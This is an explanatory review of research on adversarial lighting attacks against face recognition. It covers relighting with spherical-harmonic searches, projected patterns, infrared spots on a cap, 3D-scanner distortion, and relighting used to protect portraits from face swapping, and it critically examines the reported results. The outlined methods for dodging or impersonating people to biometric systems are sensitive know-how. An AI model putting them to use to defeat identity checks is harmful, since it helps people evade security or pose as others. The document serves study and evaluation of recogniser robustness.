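| Left cheek | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Right cheek | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Embedding | (0.60, 0) | (0.60, 0.08) | (0.58, 0.16) | (0.40, 0.80) |
| Similarity to the original | 1 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 0.447 |

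At the shifted light, the similarity rises at a rate of 0.029 with the first embedding number and falls at a rate of 0.216 with the second. Each unit of brightness added to the left cheek raises the first number by 1 and the second by 4, so the similarity changes at a rate of 0.029 − 4 × 0.216, or about −0.84. Brightening the right cheek raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 4, so the rate is about +0.89.

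Each cheek had a brightness of 0.30 at a shading of 0.60, so its brightness changes by 0.5 for each unit of shading. Even light (*a*) brightens both cheeks, and their effects nearly cancel, giving a gradient of 0.5 × (−0.84 + 0.89), or about 0.03. Light from the left (*b*) brightens one cheek and darkens the other, giving 0.5 × (−0.84 − 0.89), or about −0.87. The program therefore lowers *a* and raises *b*. Both move by 0.02, although the gradient for *b* is about 30 times as large, because the rule uses only the gradient's sign.

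If the signs stay the same and the program holds *b* at its limit of 0.20, ten steps reach the corner in the last column, where the similarity is 0.447, an angle of about 63 degrees. The left cheek ends as bright as it began, so the drop in similarity comes entirely from darkening the right one. A toy recogniser that ignored the difference between the cheeks would still give a similarity of 1 at that corner, because the attack can only exploit a sensitivity to light that the network already has.

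### Predicting the light in one pass

The iterative attack repeats its whole calculation for every photograph, while the one-pass attack does most of its computation in advance by training a network that Zhang and colleagues call ARNet. Two of ARNet's three parts, a light predictor and a renderer, form a relighting network of the DPR type, which splits a photograph into face features and light features and then draws the face again. The third part, a light changer, sits between them and turns the light features into those of a harmful light.

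Zhang and colleagues first train the light predictor and the renderer on ordinary relighting, with pairs of portraits whose lighting they know, and then freeze them. After that they train only the light changer, a small network of three layers, to minimise

similarity(embedding of the relit face, embedding of the original) + average change per pixel

ARNet is trained using the recogniser's own similarity score, without collected examples of harmful lights. Once trained, it no longer needs the recogniser and can relight a new photograph in a single run.

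The second term replaces the limit ε with a penalty on the size of the change. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Leaving the photograph alone gives a loss of 1, since the similarity is 1 and nothing has changed. A relit face with a similarity of 0.5 and an average change of 0.2 per pixel gives a loss of 0.7, so training favors it. A big change to the picture is therefore acceptable whenever it lowers the similarity by more. The penalty measures only the change in pixels, regardless of whether any real arrangement of lamps could produce it.

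The light that confuses a recogniser about a flat face may not work on a face with deep-set eyes, but a fixed light changer would give both much the same harmful light if they were photographed in the same light. Zhang and colleagues therefore add what they call a dynamic layer. An ordinary layer's weights stay fixed after training, whereas a small extra network calculates the dynamic layer's weights for each photograph from its face features. The same original light can then lead to a different harmful light for each person. Zhang and colleagues built the network with and without this layer, so its effect can be measured.

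### Nine smooth numbers and thousands of separate pixels

Most digital attacks on recognisers add noise that alters each pixel separately, which gives them a far larger space to search. A region with 37,632 dimensions has 2³⁷⁶³² corners, a number with more than 11,000 digits, compared with 512 for the nine lighting numbers. Noise can also use fine detail in the gradient that light cannot. Suppose a cheek covers 1,000 pixels. Brightening any of 550 of them lowers the score by 0.001 per unit of brightness, and brightening any of the other 450 raises it by the same amount. Noise can brighten the first group and darken the second by 0.02 each, about five levels out of 255, which lowers the score by 0.02 in total. Light changes neighbouring pixels together, so most of the effects cancel, and it has to brighten the whole cheek by 0.2, ten times as much, to get the same fall.

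For a given change per pixel, relighting is a much weaker attack than pixel noise. Its advantage is that people often see large, smooth changes of brightness on faces. Liu and colleagues compared the two at the same maximum change per pixel, about 0.82 on a scale of 0 to 1. The noise ruined the image, while the relit object still looked natural. They point out that everyday lighting varies mostly smoothly, and that a few spherical harmonics can describe only smooth variation.

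Noise is also easier to remove than a change in lighting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Light as Deception*, a study of attacks on models that connect images with text, that denoising programs often defeat faint pixel changes. A filter that smooths away fine grain barely changes the difference between a bright and a dark cheek. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide identity in face images, puts adversarial relighting in its own category because the altered light looks natural, whereas patterns projected onto a face attract attention.

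Zhang and colleagues left pixel-noise attacks out of their comparisons because those attacks can adjust every pixel independently. Their results therefore don't show how much weaker an attack is without pixel noise.

### Does the limit keep the light plausible?

The new light may be physically impossible even if each lighting number stays within ε of its original value. Real lamps only add light, so shading can never be negative. In the toy case with ε = 0.8, the largest value Zhang and colleagues try, *a* may fall to −0.20 and *b* may rise to 0.80, which makes the shading 0.60 on the left cheek and −1.00 on the right. The ε at which such lights become possible depends on the original photograph, and nothing in the objective stops the search from choosing them.

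Changing the nine numbers one by one creates a subtler problem, because in real light they depend on one another. For a single distant lamp, with *t* the cosine of the angle between the surface normal and the lamp, the nine-number shading is the sum of a constant 1/4, a degree-1 part *t*/2, and a degree-2 part (15*t*² − 5)/32. If the search kept the first two parts and reversed the sign of the third, it would create shading that no arrangement of lamps can produce. The surface directly facing the lamp would have a shading of 0.44 instead of 1.06, a surface turned 58 degrees from the lamp would be brighter, at 0.54, and the surface facing directly away would have a shading of −0.56.

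The meaning of ε also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Zhou and colleagues note that lighting can be known only up to a scale, since a longer exposure looks the same as a stronger lamp. A brightness of 0.30 can come from an albedo of 0.5 and a shading of 0.6, or an albedo of 0.25 and a shading of 1.2. An ε of 0.2 lets the shading change by a third in the first case and by a sixth in the second, although the photograph is the same.

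The permitted region also excludes many real lights, because the nine spherical harmonic coefficients cannot represent hard cast shadows. *Geometry-aware Single-image Full-body Human Relighting* lists this as a limitation of the spherical harmonic model. The search could therefore miss a real light that does more harm than any it finds.

Later relighting attacks on models that handle both images and text add explicit controls on how the picture looks. Yang and colleagues adapted earlier attacks that adjust light or colour freely and found that none was both effective and natural-looking. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes the light as several lamps, each with its own position, brightness and reach. It penalises pictures that look too different from the original, mainly to prevent overexposure and underexposure, and it penalises lamps that crowd together. Neither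 study tests whether a real lamp would have the same effect.

Relighting can also change whose face the picture appears to show. The exact Lambertian formula preserves identity because it changes only the light and keeps the albedo and shape the same, but the program has to estimate the shape. If the estimated ridge of the nose lies two pixels to the left of the real one, the relit picture has a strip of light or shadow along the real nose that looks like a different nose. The strip becomes stronger as the light moves further from the original. The one-pass attack redraws the whole face with a neural network, which may also change small features. Part of any fall in similarity may therefore come from changes to the face itself.

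Zhang and colleagues judged the relit pictures with two automatic measures of image quality that need no original for comparison, so a clean picture of the wrong person would score well on both. They did not ask people whether the relit faces still showed the same person. Random relighting within the same range has the same faults, so comparing the attack with it helps separate the effect of the search from the effect of the processing. However, the search may also select lights whose faults happen to lower the face-matching score.

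### Relighting portraits to protect them from face swapping

The same search can protect people from face swapping. Face-swapping programs put the face from a source photograph onto somebody else in a target picture, and many work for any face without extra training. They contain a component that extracts the source person's identity, much as a recogniser does. If someone alters their portrait before publishing it so that this component extracts the wrong identity, the swapped picture will not look like them. Dodging is enough for this, since any wrong identity will do.

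In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2025; extended version June 2026), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues combine relighting with faint noise to disrupt face swapping. They relight the portrait with DPR and limit the noise to 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. They search for changes that lower the similarity between the original and altered portraits on eight ArcFace models at once, so that the attack does not depend on the quirks of one network.

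They restrict the light differently from Zhang and colleagues. For each lighting number they take the mean and the standard deviation in a set of training images and define a usual range. A number inside the range costs nothing. Outside it, the objective adds a penalty

1 − exp(−z²/2)

where *z* is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The penalty therefore uses the natural spread of each number, where a single ε treats all nine alike. They fix the first two numbers at 1 and 0 to avoid poor overall lighting, which leaves seven to search. In the usual order of spherical harmonics, though, only the first number is even light, and the second describes light along one direction.

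The range is a soft limit. The penalty is 0.86 at two standard deviations, 0.99 at three, and never exceeds 1. Moving a number from three standard deviations to ten adds only another 0.01 to the penalty, so the penalty does little to bring back a number that is already well outside its usual range. A weight called β multiplies the penalties.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 celebrity portraits and five face-swapping programs that were not used in the search. For each swapped picture, a separate ArcFace model searched the 1,000 original portraits for the best match. The table shows how often the model failed to rank the right person first.

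| Face-swapping program | Unaltered portrait | Noise only | Relighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaGAN | 1.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| SimSwap | 0.7% | 21.1% | 52.3% | 69.9% |
| FaceShifter | 0.9% | 36.6% | 49.6% | 81.1% |
| DiffSwap | 44.8% | 88.7% | 72.6% | 97.0% |
| Diffface | 0.9% | 46.2% | 50.8% | 90.2% |

Even without protection, DiffSwap loses the identity in nearly half of cases, so its 97.0% overstates the benefit. The figure for Diffface with unaltered portraits is doubtful because that row of the published results matches FaceShifter's on five of six measures and may be a copying mistake. For the other three programs, protection raises the failure rate from under 2% to between 70% and 81%.

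Relighting alone worked better than noise alone on four of the five programs, even though it could adjust only seven numbers. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the space of lights is smoother, so the search is less likely to get stuck. The comparison is uneven, though, because the noise was tightly limited while the light could change the picture a great deal. When they raised the noise limit to 0.05, noise alone beat relighting on MegaGAN (62.8%) and FaceShifter (58.8%) but reached only 30.7% on SimSwap.

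Stricter control of the light (a larger β) weakens the protection. As β rises from 1 to 2 to 10, the failure rate falls from 79.6% to 76.5% to 66.5% on MegaGAN, and from 69.9% to 56.6% to 42.6% on SimSwap. Much of the effect thus comes from lights outside the usual range, at least for SimSwap.

The altered portraits also looked more flawed than the originals. Lyu and colleagues asked 72 people to rate portraits from 1 (no visible flaws) to 5 (strong flaws that seriously harm the picture). The raters gave 34.5% of the protected portraits a 4 or 5, compared with 7.4% of the originals. Two earlier methods did worse, at 61.1% and 74.1%. Lyu and colleagues describe the harm to image quality as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a rate almost five times that of the originals. The ratings also don't separate the effects of light and noise, and the raters weren't asked whether the portraits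 still looked like the people in them.

Altering a portrait to protect it against face swapping can also stop recognisers from matching it to its owner. When Lyu and colleagues altered portraits using ArcFace and compared them with the originals on three other recognisers, the similarity fell from 1 to about 0.02 on average. A person who used such a portrait as an identity photograph would probably fail to match it at any ordinary threshold.

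## Adversarial relighting: what the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues found that chosen light harmed recognition far more than random light. The harm was large only at settings that also made the pictures look less natural. When they used a real lamp to copy one of the computed lights, the score fell about 30% as much as it had in the simulation.

### Sixteen photographs of each person

The test photographs come from two public collections of faces, CelebA and VGGFace2. The test set of CelebA, the source of CelebA-HQ, has 19,962 photographs of 1,000 people, and the VGGFace2 test set has about 169,000 photographs of 500 people. Zhang and colleagues took sixteen photographs of each person, kept eight as references and relit the other eight. A recogniser then compared every relit photograph with every reference. With all 1,000 people from CelebA, this makes 64,000 genuine pairs and almost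 64 million impostor pairs.

The search lowers the similarity between a relit photograph and its original, but the test compares the relit photograph with other pictures of the same person. This comparison is closer to real use, where the stored photograph differs from the new one in pose, age and light.

Zhang and colleagues computed all the adversarial lighting using FaceNet, so the attack on FaceNet is white-box. They then tested the same relit images on ArcFace and CosFace as a transfer attack. As a baseline, they relit the faces by changing each of the nine lighting parameters by a random amount between −ε and ε.

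The random-light baseline has two weaknesses. Random changes between −ε and ε average half of ε in size, while the search often pushes values to the limit, so random light usually stays closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues also say in one passage that they computed the random pictures with the quotient formula, as in the iterative attack, and in another that they used the DPR network. If they used DPR, part of the difference between random and chosen light comes from the relighting software.

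### FaceNet under direct attack

The table gives FaceNet's AUC on CelebA under the iterative attack, along with two automatic image-quality scores, BRISQUE and NIQE. For both, a higher score means a less natural image.

| Permitted change ε | AUC, random light | AUC, chosen light | BRISQUE, random light | BRISQUE, chosen light | NIQE, chosen light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9965 | 0.9965 | 33.48 | 33.48 | 4.23 |
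| 0.1 | 0.9962 | 0.9946 | 33.44 | 33.24 | 4.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.9953 | 0.9841 | 33.40 | 34.38 | 4.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.8952 | 34.24 | 39.87 | 4.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.7245 | 38.10 | 44.68 | 5.70 |

An AUC of 0.9965 means that a genuine pair scores lower than an impostor pair in 0.35% of comparisons. At ε = 0.2, this share is 0.47% under random light and 1.6% under adversarially chosen light. The corresponding shares are 0.72% and 10.5% at ε = 0.4, and 4.9% and 27.6% at ε = 0.8. The ratio between chosen and random light is largest at ε = 0.4, where choosing the light multiplies these errors by almost 15.

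Size does not explain why chosen lighting changes cause more mistakes than random ones. A random change at ε = 0.8 typically moves the light further in total than a full chosen change at ε = 0.4, but it causes fewer than half as many mistakes.

The quality scores hardly change up to ε = 0.2 and worsen clearly from 0.4 on, so the large effect comes with visibly stranger pictures. It is hard to judge how strange from the scores, because unaltered VGGFace2 photographs have a worse BRISQUE score (41.70) than CelebA faces under chosen light at ε = 0.4. The two scores measure whether a picture's fine texture resembles that of ordinary photographs, so a face with impossible shading but clean texture can do well on them.

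The pattern is the same on VGGFace2, but with lower AUCs. FaceNet's AUC is 0.9736 on unaltered photographs. Under adversarially chosen light, it falls to 0.9533 at ε = 0.2, 0.8339 at ε = 0.4 and 0.6789 at ε = 0.8. Under random light at ε = 0.8, it falls only to 0.9116.

The one-pass attack, which predicts a harmful light with a neural network, falls between the iterative attack at ε = 0.2 and at ε = 0.4 in strength. It lowers FaceNet's AUC to 0.9633 on CelebA and 0.9156 on VGGFace2. Without the dynamic layer, which adapts the light to each face, the AUC is 0.9631 and 0.9319, so the layer strengthened the attack only on VGGFace2. The one-pass attack's images score better on quality than those of the iterative attack at ε = 0.4. In the examples Zhang and colleagues show, the iterative attack tends to light the face along one direction, while the one-pass attack produces more complicated patterns.

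### Why the AUC says little about a working system

The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would accept half of all strangers. An operator who wants an FMR of one in 10,000 uses only the first ten-thousandth of the ROC curve, where two recognisers with the same AUC can perform very differently.

An AUC of 0.9965 can correspond to very different error rates, depending on how the scores are distributed. If a recogniser scores 99.3% of genuine pairs above every impostor pair and the other 0.7% as if they were strangers, its AUC is 0.993 + 0.5 × 0.007, or 0.9965. At an FMR of one in 10,000, it wrongly rejects about 0.7% of genuine pairs. If genuine and impostor scores instead form two bell curves of equal width, the same AUC corresponds to a d-prime of 3.8, and the recogniser rejects about 46% of genuine pairs at that FMR. The two assumptions give very different error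 rates when applied to FaceNet's results on CelebA.

| Light | AUC | FNMR if a few pairs fail completely | FNMR if scores form two equal bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9965 | 0.7% | 46% |
| Random, ε = 0.4 | 0.9928 | 1.4% | 60% |
| Chosen, ε = 0.2 | 0.9841 | 3.2% | 75% |
| Chosen, ε = 0.4 | 0.8952 | 21% | 97% |

The AUC is consistent with adversarially chosen light at ε = 0.2 adding either 2.5 or 29 percentage points to FaceNet's FNMR. The two columns illustrate this uncertainty, not FaceNet's real errors. Zhang and colleagues don't report the FNMR at a fixed FMR, which would show the actual increase.

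The AUC also does not change when all scores shift equally. If relighting lowered every score by 0.2, for genuine and impostor pairs alike, a gate with a threshold fixed in advance would reject many more travellers. Because the AUC pools all the photographs, it does not show whether the attack harms most people a little or a few people a great deal.

### Transfer to ArcFace and CosFace

The pictures that Zhang and colleagues computed on FaceNet also lowered the AUC of ArcFace and CosFace on CelebA.

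| Light | FaceNet (direct attack) | ArcFace (transfer) | CosFace (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9965 | 0.9459 | 0.9613 |
| Random, ε = 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.9258 | 0.9424 |
| Random, ε = 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.8769 | 0.8842 |
| Chosen, ε = 0.2 | 0.9841 | 0.9168 | 0.9317 |
| Chosen, ε = 0.4 | 0.8952 | 0.8394 | 0.8486 |
| Chosen, ε = 0.8 | 0.7245 | 0.7300 | 0.7328 |
| One-pass attack with dynamic layer | 0.9633 | 0.8527 | 0.8668 |

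Zhang and colleagues call the transfer significant because the attack leaves ArcFace and CosFace with AUCs similar to FaceNet's or lower, but both models also had lower AUCs than FaceNet before the attack. If the scores for matching and non-matching pairs are normally distributed with equal variance, the attack at ε = 0.8 reduces FaceNet's d-prime from about 3.8 to 0.8 and ArcFace's from about 2.3 to 0.9. FaceNet then loses roughly twice as much, as one would expect from an attack computed on it. Still, at ε = 0.4 the attack lowers ArcFace's AUC by 0.11, while random light lowers it by only 0.02.

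At ε = 0.8, all three recognisers have an AUC of about 0.73, although the search used only FaceNet. If the attack relied on weaknesses specific to FaceNet, the other two should have higher AUCs. The relit images at this setting probably lose information that every recogniser needs, either because the light is very harsh or because the computed face contains errors.

ArcFace performs surprisingly poorly even on unaltered photographs. With an AUC of 0.9459, it scores a random stranger above the right person 5.4% of the time, and on VGGFace2, where its AUC is 0.8664, the rate is 13.4%. Varkarakis and colleagues found that a public ArcFace model accepted 99% of genuine pairs from the related CelebA-HQ portraits at an FMR of one in 10,000. Under the bell-curve assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.9459 would accept only about 7% at that FMR. The older FaceNet also beats ArcFace here, whereas Kang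 and colleagues measured ArcFace slightly ahead on LFW.

One possible cause is the crop. Zhang and colleagues used the same face detector to prepare the faces for all three recognisers, and a network can lose much accuracy when the crop differs from the one it was trained on, as the 2016 tests on Extended Yale B showed. Whatever the cause, a properly working ArcFace might lose less. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing recognisers against several kinds of attack, including printed face masks, reports that ArcFace tends to be more robust than other designs. The fall from 0.9459 to 0.7300 is therefore weak evidence of how ArcFace would perform in a well-built system.

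One published result looks like a misprint. On VGGFace2, ArcFace's AUC under random light is 0.8650 at ε = 0.1, 0.8604 at 0.2, 0.9455 at 0.4 and 0.7890 at 0.8. The value at ε = 0.4 would mean that random relighting made ArcFace perform much better than it did on unaltered photographs. A value of 0.8455 would fit the series.

The one-pass attack transfers comparatively well. On FaceNet its strength is closer to that of the iterative attack at ε = 0.2, but on ArcFace and CosFace it is nearly as strong as the iterative attack at ε = 0.4. Some of the drop in performance may come from the attack redrawing the face. The randomly relit pictures at ε = 0.1 partly test this, because their lighting is almost unchanged, and they lowered ArcFace's AUC by only 0.0015. If Zhang and colleagues made these pictures with DPR, redrawing a face does little harm when the lighting barely changes, though it may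 do more when the lighting changes a lot.

### Which directions of light do most harm

Zhang and colleagues looked for the light directions to which recognisers are most sensitive. For each photograph, they drew the original light and the chosen light as shading on a plain sphere and marked the point where the two spheres differed most. They then counted the marks over all the photographs. At ε = 0.1 and 0.2, the marks cluster at four positions around the centre of the sphere. At larger ε they spread, and at 0.4 and 0.8 they are most frequent at the bottom, so the recogniser appears most sensitive to light from below. When they relit a few faces at ε = 0.2, light from marked directions lowered the similarity more than light from unmarked directions.

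The four positions may result more from the search method than from any property of faces. The search moves every lighting number by the same step. If the three numbers that set the light's main direction all move by the full ε, the combined change points along a diagonal, towards the upper left, upper right, lower left or lower right. Randomly choosing whether to raise or lower each number would probably produce the same four clusters.

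This does not explain why the bottom dominates at large ε, since a random choice would favour top and bottom equally. The bottom's dominance also agrees with the ArcFace tests on relit portraits, where light from below caused the most false rejections. But the map shows only the size of a difference, so a mark at the bottom can mean that the search added light from below or removed it. The bottom also stands out at the settings that allow physically impossible light.

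### One volunteer and a lamp on a robotic arm

Zhang and colleagues tested on one volunteer whether a computed light has the same effect in a room. They photographed the volunteer's face with a fixed camera under natural light, then ran the iterative attack on the picture to compute an adversarial light. A robotic arm held an ordinary bulb. The software estimated the current lighting from the camera's picture, rendered it on a sphere and compared that sphere with one showing the target lighting. The brightest point on a sphere indicated the lamp's direction, and the size of the bright area indicated its distance. The arm moved the bulb in small steps until the two spheres roughly matched, and the camera then took a new photograph.

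| Photograph compared with the reference | FaceNet similarity | Angle between embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Natural light | 0.7099 | 45° |
| Computed harmful light | 0.3107 | 72° |
| Real lamp imitating the computed light | 0.5896 | 54° |

The score fell by 0.399 in the simulation and by 0.120 under the real lamp, which is 30% as much. Zhang and colleagues describe the real and computed pictures as very similar and conclude that the harmful light can be reproduced. The match seems looser by FaceNet's scores, which put the real photograph much closer to the one taken in natural light than to the computed picture.

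The real lamp may not have caused a false non-match. The FaceNet threshold from the PIE test corresponds to a similarity of about 0.45. At that threshold, FaceNet would reject the computed picture and accept the photograph taken under the lamp. The threshold is only a rough guide for another network, but a score of 0.59 is well above it.

The lamp, the relighting software, or both could explain the missing 70%. A single bulb cannot produce every combination of the nine numbers or remove light from any part of the face. It also casts shadows that the formula leaves out, and the arm only approximates the target. The computed picture may also contain errors around the nose and eyes that lower the score but do not occur in the room. The software already estimates the light that the lamp achieved, so relighting the original photograph with that estimate would help separate these explanations.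 A score near 0.59 would suggest that the lamp caused the gap, and a score near 0.31 would suggest that the software did.

Zhang and colleagues also do not report how much the volunteer's score varied in unchanged light, where blinking, movement and changes of expression make scores differ somewhat between photographs. They mention that random relighting affected the score only slightly, but they do not describe moving the bulb to random positions.

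The test therefore supports only the claim that a lamp positioned by this method lowered FaceNet's score for one person by 0.12. It can't establish a success rate, because a method that worked on only one person in twenty would still succeed in a single trial 5% of the time. It also did not cover ArcFace or CosFace under a real lamp, or a person walking past the camera. A stronger test would use a few dozen volunteers, lamps at both chosen and random positions, repeated photographs in each light, and a threshold fixed beforehand.

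### Later work and newer recognisers

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments or published a test of the same attack on recognisers newer than ArcFace and CosFace. *Face De-Identification*, the July 2026 survey, covers 112 methods of hiding identity and lists only two under adversarial illumination. One uses projected patterns to attack 3D face scanners, and the other, by Zhang and colleagues, targets ordinary cameras. The survey classes Zhang's method as physical, although it was physically tested on only one volunteer. The survey also notes that physical methods in general lack standard benchmarks and tests across different systems and thresholds.

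The closest later evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose method of protecting portraits from face swapping also searches over spherical harmonic lighting. They counted failed searches and also measured similarity with Amazon's commercial face recognition service, which scores pairs from 0 to 100 and was not used in the search. The scores below compare the original portrait with the face-swapped picture made from it.

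| Face-swapping program | Unaltered portrait | Relighting only | Faint noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaGAN | 69.7 | 34.7 | 35.1 |
| SimSwap | 69.3 | 31.1 | 40.8 |
| FaceShifter | 70.6 | 33.6 | 32.6 |

Relighting alone halved the commercial score for all three programs. When an ArcFace model searched the 1,000 original portraits, relighting also pushed the right person down to an average of 63 to 78 places from the top of the list, compared with 3 to 13 places with faint noise.

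This shows that a light computed on some recognisers can mislead the identity component of other networks. It does not replicate the work of Zhang and colleagues, because the commercial service scored new pictures drawn by the face-swapping programs, not the relit portraits, and those programs may have magnified the effect of the light. The direct comparison of portraits on three other recognisers does not isolate the effect of the light either, because those portraits also contained noise.

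Zhang and colleagues had suggested that the attack could also test programs that estimate heart rate from video, and in *Lighting is Unreliable*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this with relit videos of faces. For face recognition, the newer AdaFace was steady under the brightness and contrast changes used by Kang and colleagues, which is a reason to expect some resistance to adversarial relighting. However, Kang and colleagues did not search for the worst case or change the light's direction.

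## Light patterns projected onto the face

Room light falls smoothly across a face, so choosing a particular lamp can stop a recogniser from identifying a person but will rarely make them match a specific other person. A projector can light each small patch of skin differently. Researchers have used projected patterns to impersonate chosen people in small trials, with success rates from 40% to over 90%.

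### How a projector paints a face

A projector adds its light to whatever is already in the room. For matte skin, the camera records

image = albedo × (ambient shading + projected light)

The ambient shading changes slowly across the face, and nine numbers describe it well, but the projected light can have a different value at every point. An attacker can therefore choose a target brightness for each point, divide it by the albedo, subtract the ambient shading and project what remains.

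Suppose a cheek has an albedo of 0.6 and the room lighting gives it a shading of 0.3, so its brightness is 0.18. A projector that can add up to 0.7 to the shading can give any point on the cheek a brightness between 0.18 and 0.60. It can draw a dark edge by lighting the skin on both sides of a thin line but not the line, and a recogniser may take that edge for the side of a narrower nose. A lamp can't do this because it brightens the whole cheek together.

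A projector can't remove light, so the brightness can't fall below 0.18. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, projected a pattern onto a metal stop sign that made a classifier label it a speed limit 30 sign. They started from uniform projected light so that the pattern could make points darker as well as brighter than that level. Strong ambient light reduces the contrast. At a shading of 0.3, the brightest possible point on the cheek is 3.3 times as bright as the darkest. The ratio falls to 1.8 at a shading of 0.9 and to 1.07 in sunlight with a shading of 10, where the pattern almost disappears.

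Impersonation needs a pattern with many separately adjustable patches more than dodging does, because the embedding has to move towards one particular person. Small changes to nine lighting numbers can move a 512-dimensional embedding in at most nine independent directions. If the target lies in a random direction, those changes can move the embedding only about 13% of the way to it. A pattern with thousands of separate patches is not limited to nine directions.

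### Infrared spots from a cap

In *Invisible Mask* (2018), Zhou, Tang and colleagues mounted small infrared lights under the peak of a cap. People can't see this light, but most ordinary camera sensors register it as a faint purple. They assumed an attacker who knows the recogniser exactly and has one photograph of the victim, but can't tamper with the camera or its software. The recogniser was a public version of FaceNet.

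For dodging, the researchers made the light strong enough to stop the software from finding landmarks on the face. One experimenter wore the cap for a five-second video while turning their head, and the software found no face in any frame. The reported 100% dodging rate is based on this one person. The attack defeated face detection rather than recognition, so a camera searching a crowd would miss the wearer, but a gate would find no face and keep the traveller waiting.

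For impersonation, the search adjusts 21 numbers, which set the position, size and brightness of five round spots and one overall strength. Zhou and colleagues picked four victims at random from LFW photographs that already scored fairly close to the experimenter. They report that the experimenter passed as all four, although in one case the calibrated lights needed further adjustment by hand to reach the threshold.

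They also ran the search in simulation, without real lights, for three attackers against the photographs in LFW. They grouped the victims by squared distance from the attacker. The threshold was 1.242, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.38.

| Squared distance before the attack | Cosine similarity | Share of victims for whom the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.242 to 1.4 | 0.38 to 0.30 | 73–76% |
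| 1.4 to 1.55 | 0.30 to 0.23 | 47–48% |
| 1.55 to 1.7 | 0.23 to 0.15 | 14–19% |

The paper's reported success rate of over 70% applies only to victims who nearly matched the attacker beforehand. On average, the spots of light reduced the squared distance between attacker and victim by about 0.23, which raises their cosine similarity by 0.11. Zhou and colleagues excluded victims at a distance above 1.7, and strangers can easily be that far apart. They point out that a group of attackers could send whichever member looks most like the victim.

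The tests with real lights were small because of health concerns. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the infrared light on the skin was about 50% stronger than sunlight, so they did not recruit a large group of volunteers, and the experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure. In *Omni-Angle Assault*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) put ultraviolet emitters on a hat and report higher success rates from several angles against recognisers whose inner workings the attacker doesn't know.

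### Fifty people in front of a projector

Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, tested attacks with 50 volunteers, using an ordinary webcam and a visible-light projector. The attacker has at least one photograph of the target, though not the one enrolled in the system, and knows roughly how the site is lit. They ran white-box attacks on two open-source recognisers, FaceNet and SphereFace, and a transfer attack on a commercial system, using patterns computed on FaceNet.

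Each volunteer sat in a room with fixed lighting and moved their head naturally for about 30 seconds with the pattern projected onto their face. An impersonation succeeded if any image from that time scored above the threshold for a false match rate of one in 10,000.

| Task | Attempts per system | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate one fixed celebrity | 25 | 92% | 84% | 60% |
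| Impersonate one of three given celebrities | 15 | 93% | 80% | – |
| Impersonate the five most similar people in LFW | 50, by 10 people | 88% | 78% | – |
| Dodge | 10 | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The volunteers did no better against the people they most resembled than against a celebrity they did not choose, but success with the infrared spots depended heavily on the initial resemblance. This difference would make sense if attacks work better when the pattern can vary more freely, though the two studies also used different thresholds.

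The commercial result is the most relevant to deployed systems, but it is imprecise. Fifteen successes in 25 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 39% and 79%, and seven in ten with a rate between 35% and 93%. Counting an attempt as successful if any image matches also gives the attacker many tries, but this can't explain much of the result, because even 300 independent images at an FMR of one in 10,000 would produce a false match only 3% of the time.

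When someone is trying to dodge recognition, a system that films them for 30 seconds also gets many chances to match them. Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether a dodging volunteer had to avoid a match in every image or only in one. They also report no comparison with plain projected light, so some of the dodging may come from glare that any bright projector would cause.

The attack failed when the light covered most of the face and the detector could no longer find it, when strong room light or a directional lamp overpowered the pattern, when the head was turned too far, or when the projection was out of focus. Nguyen and colleagues had not yet systematically tested other thresholds or other rooms.

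### Misleading a 3D scanner

Some devices measure the shape of the face, which light and dark patterns on the skin do not change. One common method, structured light, projects stripes onto the face and photographs them from a slightly different position. The stripes shift sideways depending on how far away the skin is, and the scanner calculates depth from the shift. If the projector and camera are 10 centimetres apart and the face is 50 centimetres away, a point that is one centimetre closer shifts its stripe by about 2 millimetres. An attacker who can move the stripe by 2 millimetres can therefore make the scanner record a one-centimetre bump that doesn't exist.

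*Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses projected light to distort the depth a 3D scanner measures, under two threat models. In one, the attacker controls the scanner's own projector and alters its stripes. In the other, which is more realistic, the attacker adds light from a second projector. Earlier attacks used 3D-printed objects, which could only shift points near the real surface, whereas light can make a point appear at almost any depth.

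In simulation, the attack made five recognition networks misidentify a face about 95% of the time (dodging) and take it for a randomly chosen person 47% of the time (impersonation). Impersonation rates ranged from 26% to 62% across the networks. With ten real people and a scanner that Li and colleagues built, 90% of dodging attempts and 40% of impersonation attempts succeeded in both threat models.

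These rates are hard to apply to a phone or a door lock. The networks assign every scan to one of the people they were trained on, so a dodge succeeds whenever the scan is assigned to the wrong person. A phone compares a scan only with its owner's and rejects any scan that scores below a threshold, so the same dodge would only keep the phone locked. The attacker also needs to know the network, because dodging patterns computed on one network fooled another only 17% to 54% of the time.

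### What the pattern loses on its way to the camera

The image that reaches the recogniser differs from the digital pattern sent to the projector. Gnanasambandam and colleagues warn that background light, the object's reflectance and the projector's uneven response can turn an optimal digital pattern into a completely different one. In *VIPA*, which attacks object classifiers, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) describe these changes step by step. The projector converts the pattern's digital values to light nonlinearly and blurs them. The surface reflects part of the light, depending on its material and angle. Ambient light adds to the reflection, and the camera then compresses the brightness and clips anything too bright.

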